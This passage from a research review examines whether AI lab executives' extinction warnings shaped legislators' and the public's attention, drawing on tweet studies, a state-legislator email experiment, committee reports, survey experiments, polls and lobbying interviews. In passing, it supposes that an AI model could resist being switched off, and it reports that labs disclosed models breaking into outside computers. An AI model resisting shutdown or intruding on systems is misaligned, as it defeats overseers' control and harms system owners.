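| 7 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 11 |

The forecast from legislators' own messages is off by an average of 3.7 messages a week, while the forecast from executives' messages is always right. Legislators' counts don't predict what executives post a week later, so the executives seem to lead. A real study would estimate the forecasting rule from far more data, because almost any rule can fit seven weeks by chance.

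Now suppose that a lab released a powerful new model in week 3 and another in week 6. Executives commented at once, while legislators took a week to consult their staff. The counts would be the same even if no legislator had read what the executives wrote. A researcher can guard against this by adding the release dates to the forecast. If the dates predict legislators' messages as accurately as the executives' messages do, the researcher cannot tell which explanation is right. Lab executives are especially likely to appear to lead legislators when they don't, because they know about their own companies' releases before anyone else does.

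Real results are seldom as clear as the invented ones. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) applied this test to the Twitter activity of British members of Parliament and journalists. It found a clear leader on only one of four topics, COVID, where journalists' activity predicted MPs' activity. On Ukraine, journalists' activity predicted MPs' activity over the following week, but MPs' activity also predicted journalists' activity six and seven days later. Each group's activity also predicted the other's on Brexit and the cost of living.

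### The public and Congress from 2017 to 2019

Schiff, who counted the frames in congressional messages on AI, also tested whether the public led Congress or followed it. The study used 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, from 2017 to 2019. AI was then a minor subject in Congress. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets in those years, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted mentioned AI.

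Software assigned a frame to any message that contained at least one word from that frame's list, so a message could have more than one frame or none. The ethics list included "bias" and "privacy" but also "safe", "threat" and "humanity", so a warning that AI threatened humanity would have counted as ethics. These shares are Schiff's counts divided by each group's total.

| Frame | Public tweets | Congress tweets | *New York Times* articles |
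|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 5.0% | 28.0% | 67.9% |
| Innovation | 18.9% | 28.2% | 89.6% |
| Competition | 3.9% | 12.7% | 68.5% |

One listed word is enough to assign a frame, and an article has many more words than a tweet, so the newspaper's high shares do not mean that its reporters cared far more about ethics or China. If every tweet-length passage had a 5 percent chance of containing an ethics word, an article made of 30 such passages would have a 79 percent chance of containing at least one. Schiff checked the software's coding by hand for 1,000 tweets from each group but did not check the articles.

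The public and Congress are easier to compare because both columns count tweets. Members of Congress were more than five times as likely as the public to use the ethics frame and more than three times as likely to use the competition frame. Competition rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about a quarter of congressional messages on AI in 2019, and ethics rose to about half.

Schiff then removed long-term trends and compared the groups week by week. The table shows how much one group's messages rose above their weekly average when the other group's rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a count usually varies. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the two groups' messages were unrelated, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

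| Messages about | Rise in Congress when the public's rose | Rise in the public when Congress's rose |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 2.4% (p = 0.002) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 1.7% (p = 0.042) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 2.8% (p = 0.161) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 1.4% (p = 0.694) |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics or competition. The newspaper's link with Congress was smaller, at 13.1 percent for AI in general. The effects are tiny in absolute terms, since the 22.4 percent rise amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. That percentage may also be too high, because it assumes an average of 6.66 congressional tweets a week. The total of 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.4 a week, which would make the rise about 16 percent.

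The difference between the two columns is weaker evidence of who led than it looks. Both columns compare messages sent in the same week, so they cannot show who moved first. The p-values in each row are also similar, which suggests the link was about equally strong in both directions. The percentages can differ just because Congress's small counts fluctuate more. If Congress's weekly total typically varies by 50 percent and the public's by 5 percent, a correlation of 0.4 between them would appear as a 20 percent effect on Congress and a 2 percent effect on the public, even if neither influenced the other.

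A further model, which uses counts from earlier weeks for all three groups, gives the public's lead better support. It attributes 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's messages about AI to the public and 4 to 5 percent to the newspaper, while other groups explain only 1 to 2 percent of the public's variation. But Schiff reports no significant effect in simpler models that used only the previous one, two or three weeks. A public lead is plausible, but these data don't establish it firmly.

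The result for ethics is also less conclusive than "not on ethics" suggests. The estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it may not differ reliably from the estimate for innovation. Barberá and colleagues, whom Schiff cites, found in 2019 that the general public did not lead Congress across 100 policy topics, so AI would be unusual if the public led on it.

People who add #AI to their tweets are not typical of the public. Schiff describes them as having a heightened stake or interest in the subject, and mentions no step that removed companies or their executives. Some of the influence the study attributes to the public could therefore have come from the industry.

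The competition result leaves the most room for elite influence. Congress increasingly discussed rivalry with other countries, but the amount of discussion was almost unrelated to the public's messages on the subject. Schiff suggests that legislators may have looked only to geopolitical and military experts. Industry was already a recognised source of expertise. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Nearly all of them called for public participation, but most of their concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government. The events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and geopolitics.

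### State, local and foreign legislators

State legislators follow Congress as well as their own voters. *Bottom Up?* analysed more than 122 million Twitter messages that state and national actors sent in 2018 and 2021, on all issues, not just AI. According to PoliSciData's summary, state legislators responded reliably to debates among members of Congress and strongly to the public in their own states, but only moderately to regional media. If AI follows the same pattern, an executive who persuades members of Congress may also reach state legislators without lobbying them.

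Few studies cover the years in which lab executives became prominent. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers that used the same questions in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two surveys, and by 2023 a majority of Republicans favoured it. The timing is equally consistent with the executives' warnings and the release of ChatGPT, and two surveys are not enough to separate their effects.

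Speeches in foreign parliaments suggest that legislators have increasingly turned to AI's effects on work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined 33 parliaments and found that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. The share of AI debate about work, including jobs, skills and control of the workplace, grew from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Executives have warned about jobs too, so this growth does not rule out their influence, but it makes it unlikely that their warnings about extinction have crowded out everyday concerns.

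### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of shared events. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all those in the United States. They sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to an online seminar on AI for state legislators.

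The six emails combined three kinds of content with two frames. Each email told a story, gave expert information with fact sheets, or, as the control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and its story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China. The other stressed social and ethical implications, and its story was about Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

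The researchers measured whether anyone clicked through to the further material, or registered for or attended the seminar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group for expert information and 34 percent higher for stories. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 control offices had responded, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the other emails. Stories and expert information were about equally effective, and so were the two frames, regardless of the legislators' party.

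A story attracted as many legislators as technical expertise did, and the competition frame was not especially good at getting attention, at least in state legislatures in 2021. An advocate with a good account of one wrongful arrest could do as well as one who warned about China. These results count against the common assumptions that executives have influence because the labs have abundant technical expertise or because they warn about competition.

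Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Early messages may therefore matter more than later ones. If so, whoever reached legislators first after ChatGPT's release would have had an advantage.

The experiment measured attention, which legislators can give to a message they disagree with. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, but the emails went to legislators already known as champions of the issue. In the AI experiment, the control email linked to an organisation's website, which is less interesting than a story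 about a wrongful arrest. Part of the 28 and 34 percent may reflect the appeal of any material on AI.

The sender was a think tank, and neither frame mentioned extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether an executive's name would have brought more clicks or whether the catastrophe frame would have done better than the two it tested.

### How state AI policy became partisan

The emails engaged both parties equally, but Republican and Democratic legislators say they would listen to different people. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, asking them to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The parties ranked academics similarly on specific questions, both those about ethics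 and those about security and competitiveness.

Only 129 of 7,355 legislators (about 2 percent) answered the survey, so its percentages are rough. About 65 percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about the method, with two-thirds of Democrats preferring formal regulation and 53 percent of Republicans preferring looser government oversight.

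Jacobson and colleagues also studied four episodes of lawmaking between 2019 and 2022. They identify four factors that can make AI a partisan issue: how a bill defines the problem, which policy tool it uses, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area it falls under. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required developers to show that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. After objections, its sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. Illinois passed a bipartisan law in 2019 requiring employers to notify job applicants before using AI to review their video interviews. A 2021 amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race drew Republican opposition.

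Two Colorado bills show how the choice of witnesses might matter. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. The academics may have made the difference, but the second bill also restricted police and schools rather than insurers.

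Industry lost the 2021 vote despite its many witnesses, so a strong presence at a hearing does not guarantee influence over the result. It may even provoke opposition. Jacobson and colleagues list technology executives and civil rights groups among the advocates whose partisan associations can have this effect. A chief executive's endorsement might therefore win a bill Republican votes but lose it Democratic ones.

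The four cases are all bills that became law, because such bills leave fuller records. This excludes cases where companies stopped a bill before a vote, which is the kind of influence Bachrach and Baratz thought political scientists were missing. None of the four concerned frontier models.

Summaries of other research differ on how much party control mattered. According to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, work by Chinnu Parinandi shows that partisan alignments and institutional capacity affected which states adopted consumer protections on AI. In Jacobson and colleagues' summary of related work by Parinandi and others, individual legislators' party and ideology mattered increasingly, but one party's control of a state government did not explain which states passed laws.

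### Who informed the state AI committees

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI before legislating, and analysed all 18 committees that had published a report. They conclude that "industry voices carried disproportionate weight in contributing to committees".

Migineishvili and colleagues' best evidence comes from New Jersey, where 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, including Microsoft and several startups. Another 11 were academics and only three represented civic groups, although the committee's report called for public engagement and inclusivity. Kentucky's committee heard from government representatives and from people at Microsoft and Google. The researchers give detailed numbers only for New Jersey. They also did not test whether committees with more industry participants reached different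 conclusions, so the study does not show whether participation led to influence.

The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. For each of nine areas, the researchers gave each report up to two points for how fully it covered the benefits and up to two for the risks. Government services scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, while health scored 23 and 17. The reports also tended to treat AI as unavoidable and rarely considered slowing or refusing its adoption, much as Leach found in the Senate hearings. Industry might have encouraged this outlook, but ten of the committees aimed to improve government operations with AI, so they had reason to emphasise benefits whoever advised them.

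None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. About three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm (the paper gives 16 percent in one place and 13 percent in another). 61 percent mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and half mentioned systems that work less well for some groups.

Migineishvili and colleagues compare these figures with academic papers on AI risk, 48 percent of which discuss AI pursuing its own goals. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the papers come from a collection chosen for classifying risks. Even so, it is striking that none of the committee reports discuss this risk. All but one of the committees were formed in 2023 or 2024, when the heads of the leading labs were publicly warning about extinction. If those warnings had set the states' agenda, at least some of the reports should reflect them. The committees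 may have left the subject to the federal government, but their reports don't support the idea that talk of catastrophe displaced discrimination from state policymaking.

### A study of executives' influence

None of these studies counts executives' statements as a separate series, and no other study that does so has turned up, although one may exist. Without that series, researchers cannot compare how closely legislators' attention follows executives with how closely it follows academics, journalists or voters.

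Coding executives' public statements would be practical. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed what the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly say about AI risks, and estimated that 62 percent acknowledge none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. A study of influence would need to code dated statements by named executives in the same way, and count the catastrophe, competition and open-source frames separately for each day. It should also distinguish volunteered statements from answers to questions, and exclude invited testimony.

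The researcher would build matching counts for academics and campaigners, for news articles, for the public and for legislators' speeches, posts and bills, and would count separately news that only reports an executive's words. The model would also include the dates of AI releases, security incidents and major Chinese announcements. Executives would appear to lead if their earlier statements still improved the forecast of legislators' attention after accounting for these other factors, and if legislators' earlier statements did not predict executives' statements equally well. The evidence would be stronger if legislators also took up a distinctive proposal from executives, such as a particular threshold for licensing, that had not circulated before.

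This method would still miss private meetings, and an executive who anticipated what legislators were about to discuss could still look influential. A field experiment would deal better with the second problem. Researchers could use the extinction statement of May 2023, which both lab executives and academics signed. They could email the statement to state legislators and randomly vary which signatories the email named, without deceiving anyone. Another group of legislators could receive an argument about China from the same executives. Clicks would show whether the executives' names attracted more attention, and the legislators' speeches and bills over the following year would show whether that attention lasted.

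## Survey experiments on how risk messages affect the public

Experiments are easier to run on the public than on legislators, and several researchers have tested how warnings about AI affect readers. Warnings of extinction make readers somewhat more worried about extinction, but don't consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Polls from late 2026 suggest that Americans still rank jobs and hacking well above extinction.

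### The distraction claim as a prediction

In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many critics of the AI industry made the same complaint, as did some people inside it. In November, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems.

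*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype about AI, more investment in it, and a more prominent role for technology executives. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing today. The paper objects that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment need not distract anyone. But it accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms.

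The claim can be tested when it is about individual readers. If attention is limited, or if a biased hiring program seems trivial compared with human extinction, people who have just read about extinction should rate bias, misinformation and job losses as less serious than people who haven't do. But a frightening article could also make readers more suspicious of AI in general, and so raise their concern about these harms.

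### Three experiments on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the prediction three times in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, an online research panel, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology but were not otherwise representative of either country.

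In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not vary between groups.

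Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June, they asked all three questions.

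The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
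| AI's capability of causing existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
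| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also went up, although only one of them was statistically significant after the adjustment. The distraction claim predicts that they would go down.

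The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The abstract says the headlines raised concern about catastrophe "without diminishing" worries about immediate harms, which is therefore a stronger claim than the results support, and the paper elsewhere calls those results mixed. The larger June experiment did not find the same drop, and its figures imply that the true effect in that sample was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. But half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas June participants rated every statement. Either difference might matter, so the May version would be worth running again.

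Participants worried more about immediate harms to begin with. In June they rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, and about equal on impact. They evidently thought extinction would be very bad but unlikely.

Some limits of the design favour a finding of no distraction. People can raise every score on a set of rating scales at once, but attention to one subject often leaves less for another. Someone might give bias the same rating as before and still spend the next month reading only about extinction. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news, and the experiments did not vary who gave the warning.

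### Why newsrooms, funders and legislators are a separate matter

Institutions have to divide a fixed amount of space, money or time among risks, even though a reader can become more worried about all of them at once. A Senate subcommittee that spends a morning on loss of control can't spend that morning on faulty benefits software, even if every member remains concerned about both. So discussion of extinction could displace other subjects in Congress without changing anyone's opinion.

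*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that talk of long-term risks distracts individuals from present ones, but leaves open how such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes also qualified her conclusion, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

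The evidence on institutions is more limited because researchers can't randomly assign newspapers or foundations to hear extinction warnings. The content analyses of news found more coverage of discrimination than of existential risk. In August 2023, months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million. Its 2021 grant to the same group was $570,000 over five years. These facts are evidence against a severe loss of attention to harms such as discrimination, but they can't show how much attention those harms would have received if the executives had said nothing.

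### Longer messages

People who hear a full argument may change their minds far more than people who read headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Those who had known least about the subject tended to change their estimates most.

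This audience doesn't represent the public well, because people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and half of them already put the risk at 50 percent or more before anyone spoke. The survey also compared the audience's answers before and after the event, with no randomly chosen group that heard a different talk, so some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. It shows that the argument can persuade interested listeners, who may include the sort of people who advise legislators.

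The wider public may also respond more to a whole article than to a sentence. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues told some Americans in one sentence that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent in that group and 58 percent among people who read no message. In May 2024, a national survey experiment with 3,165 Americans used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other how it would damage them. The articles changed people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it.

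The texts in these two experiments differed in content as well as length. The 2024 article on risks described everyday problems, such as students never learning to write. It may have worked better because it was longer or because readers could picture what it described.

### Which warnings make people want to act

An executive's warning matters more to legislators if voters act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

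The survey used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. Messages that people often chose as most compelling and seldom as least compelling received high scores. This method avoids a common problem with ordinary ratings, where respondents call everything important.

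Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about jobs and children did well regardless of wording. In focus groups, however, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain, so jobs messages might produce less political pressure than their score suggests.

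Trippenbach and colleagues openly state a campaigning purpose. They take extinction risk seriously, but want campaigners to build public demand for regulation by talking about everyday concerns instead. They first argue on psychological grounds that talk of extinction will fail, partly because people avoid reminders of death, and then present the message test as confirmation. They also chose the messages. Each theme had only three, so one weak message could lower the whole theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist did so badly that removing it raised the average to zero, the neutral point.

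The method measures only relative appeal, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The result also doesn't apply to all catastrophic risks. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which Amodei warned the Senate about in 2023, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe with a weapon and an attacker than one caused by the AI itself.

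If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, concern about jobs and children could create support for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is partly the reverse of the usual claim that attention to one kind of risk distracts from the other. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero after the extinction statement and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a rough measure of concern, but the timing suggests that a news story about a child raised more concern than the extinction statement, which the heads of three leading labs had signed.

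FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger set of tests, three survey experiments on AI and bias with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message, for instance that AI amplifies society's prejudices as an amplifier boosts sound, and then answered questions about AI and policies to prevent harm. A control group read nothing. The experiments ended before the extinction statement, and none of the messages mentioned extinction, so the results cannot show whether bias and extinction compete as subjects.

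FrameWorks' pilot survey of 250 people is more relevant to the catastrophe frame. When asked to define AI, some respondents described a sentient, autonomous being. This idea became less prominent in people's answers after they read a one-sentence definition of AI as a process that finds patterns in data. Some public fear of AI may therefore come from imagining AI as a sentient being, an idea that a plain description can weaken. The executives' warnings don't depend on that idea, since a model that isn't sentient could still resist being switched off or help someone make a virus.

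### Whether it matters who gives the warning

No published experiment appears to compare a warning from a lab's chief executive with the same warning from a scientist or an official. The closest is *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), which in April 2026 gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from one of six sources: AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. Zhang measured how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI, but the published data don't include results. The study also varied whether the risk was visible, so each of its 12 groups had about 53 people, too few to detect small differences. In an American-style test of messages about AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

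In principle, an executive's warning could be unusually convincing, because people don't expect a company to criticise its own product, but it could also look like salesmanship. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes one communications adviser who sees the warnings partly as fundraising and another who says they may reflect genuine concern.

Polls suggest that many people already distrust AI executives. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, describes a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab that asked 1,088 young Americans whether they trusted nine industry leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted all nine. According to TechSpot, Nadella was the most trusted at 35 percent, followed by Altman (31 percent), Musk (30 percent) and Zuckerberg (29 percent). Amodei was trusted by 24 percent.

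Warning people about AI evidently hasn't made Amodei popular with the young, but the poll may exaggerate their distrust. For Nadella, 35 percent said they trusted him and 65 percent said they didn't. These add up to 100, which suggests that respondents could not answer "don't know", so people who had never heard of Amodei may have chosen distrust by default. *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, did offer "not sure". Even for Altman, who is much better known than Amodei, 36 percent chose it, while 50 percent viewed him unfavourably and 14 percent favourably.

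A company's reputation can differ from its leader's. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic came 15th in a May 2026 ranking of the 100 most visible brands. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a one-point gap in 2024. Republicans might therefore be more receptive than Democrats to an OpenAI executive's warning, although they are less worried.

Americans were once more trusting of technology companies. GovAI (2019), a research centre, found that they trusted these companies more than the government to manage AI. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent thought they did. Scientists who work on AI might not be much better messengers. The Annenberg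 Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed them more negatively than scientists in general.

Executives can set the agenda even for people who distrust them. Someone who thinks Altman is exaggerating to raise money may still think about extinction more often than before. But distrust should make people harder to persuade, including about the remedy.

### What Americans worried about in late 2026

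Two polls in the autumn of 2026 asked about several dangers or priorities at once, so the public's ranking can be compared with the executives'. The first surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, soon after leaders of frontier labs had called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of them thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans holding that view. ABC News published the second poll on October 21 in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

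| Subject | Who has stressed it | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computers | Amodei | 73% see a high risk |
| Loss of many jobs | Amodei, Altman | 65% see a high risk, and about 80% call protecting workers highly important |
| Loss of human control | Amodei, Hassabis | About 80% call keeping AI under human control highly important |
| Human extinction | Signatories of the 2023 statement | 33% see a high risk |
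| Competition with China | Altman, Amodei | Slightly under half call it highly important |

The figures on importance come from the September poll, as described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and the figures on high risk come from the October poll. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because people can want the government to prevent something they think unlikely. In the October poll, 62 percent also saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 percent saw a high risk of greater inequality. Extinction had the lowest share of the five dangers.

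Executives rank AI risks differently from one another, but the public's ranking differs from any they have published. In July 2026, Amodei ranked authoritarian governments overtaking the United States first, and Altman's 2024 essay focused on the same danger. Respondents to the September poll ranked competing with China below workers, human control, the environment, the economy and innovation. Executives and both parties in Congress have talked about a race for years, but this has not made competition with China the public's main concern about AI.

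The public's views are closest to Amodei's on hacking and human control. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the summer that their models had broken into outside computers, so people could have learned to fear hacking from those reports without reading any executive's essay. "Human control" is also vague. One respondent may have been thinking of *Terminator*, as a truck driver quoted in Fortune was, and another of a person checking an automated loan decision.

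AI specialists also differ from the public, and the executives might be expected to resemble the specialists more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The experts were far from a consensus, as even the leading concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by only 26.8 percent. Centralised power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent) followed. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. Cyberattacks are the main concern that the experts, the public and Amodei share.

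The trend over time doesn't follow the executives' warnings closely either. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. This suggests that the warnings of 2023 didn't make a lasting impression, though something else, such as people's own use of AI, may have outweighed them. The recent worsening has been sharpest among young adults, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links their rising concern to jobs.

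Political parties may now influence the public's view of the danger more than executives do. In the October poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Many Republicans may have followed President Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax, but Democrats could equally have grown more worried because they distrusted his handling of AI.

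One in three Americans is still a large share for a danger that readers in 2024 considered much less likely than immediate harms. The executives may have helped make the idea familiar. ABC News gives no earlier figures for the same question, so the poll can't show whether the share has grown since the lab heads signed the extinction statement.

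## Private lobbying, and whether the warnings serve the companies

Executives who fail to move the public can still talk to policymakers directly. Much of this lobbying is private, so researchers rely on interviews, news reports and legally required disclosures. These sources show that the industry spends heavily on lobbying and mostly argues against rules. They contain much less about extinction, although critics often call the industry's extinction warnings its cleverest form of lobbying.

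### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts on the European Union or Britain. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

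Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management, such as keeping quiet about what data a model was trained on. Media capture and the status of executives came up in seven each. These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works, and the table may have prompted some answers.

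The interviewees described several arguments companies use to set the agenda. Companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would lose the United States an AI arms race with China. They also argue against regulation by saying that open-source models drive economic growth, that AI developers are too important to be interfered with, or that safety comes at the expense of innovation.

Companies also influence which harms officials discuss. An expert at a British think tank described workshops and presentations at which companies framed which risks were important. An AI ethics researcher said that attention to generated text and images allows police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored. The researcher added that when someone uses a language model for surveillance, the company that developed it says the problem has nothing to do with the company.

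Legislators without a draft of their own may start from a company's. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 document that ties the company's safeguards to how capable its models become, and the voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House that year. A think-tank executive said such announcements in effect set the regulatory agenda. Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful, since self-regulation can do some good.

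The choice of metrics can narrow the debate too. The ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, though it is a tiny part of the problem. An image model could depict doctors of every background and still put illustrators out of work. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. Civil society groups without engineers can then contribute little to the debate, even though it began as a political one.

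None of these examples is a warning of extinction. The interviewees' remarks about status even suggest that companies use it to play down the danger. An expert at a technical research organisation said that companies opposing regulation present "the builders" as people who understand AI too well to be afraid of it. An executive's prestige can help with any message, since some politicians want to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", as an employee of a European think tank put it.

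Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying so while legislators are still debating the rules. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on what a captured policy looked like. Most feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to be planning this. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

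The interviews are now almost three years old. Anthropic did not begin federal lobbying until the month after they ended.

### Capture patterns in a hundred news articles

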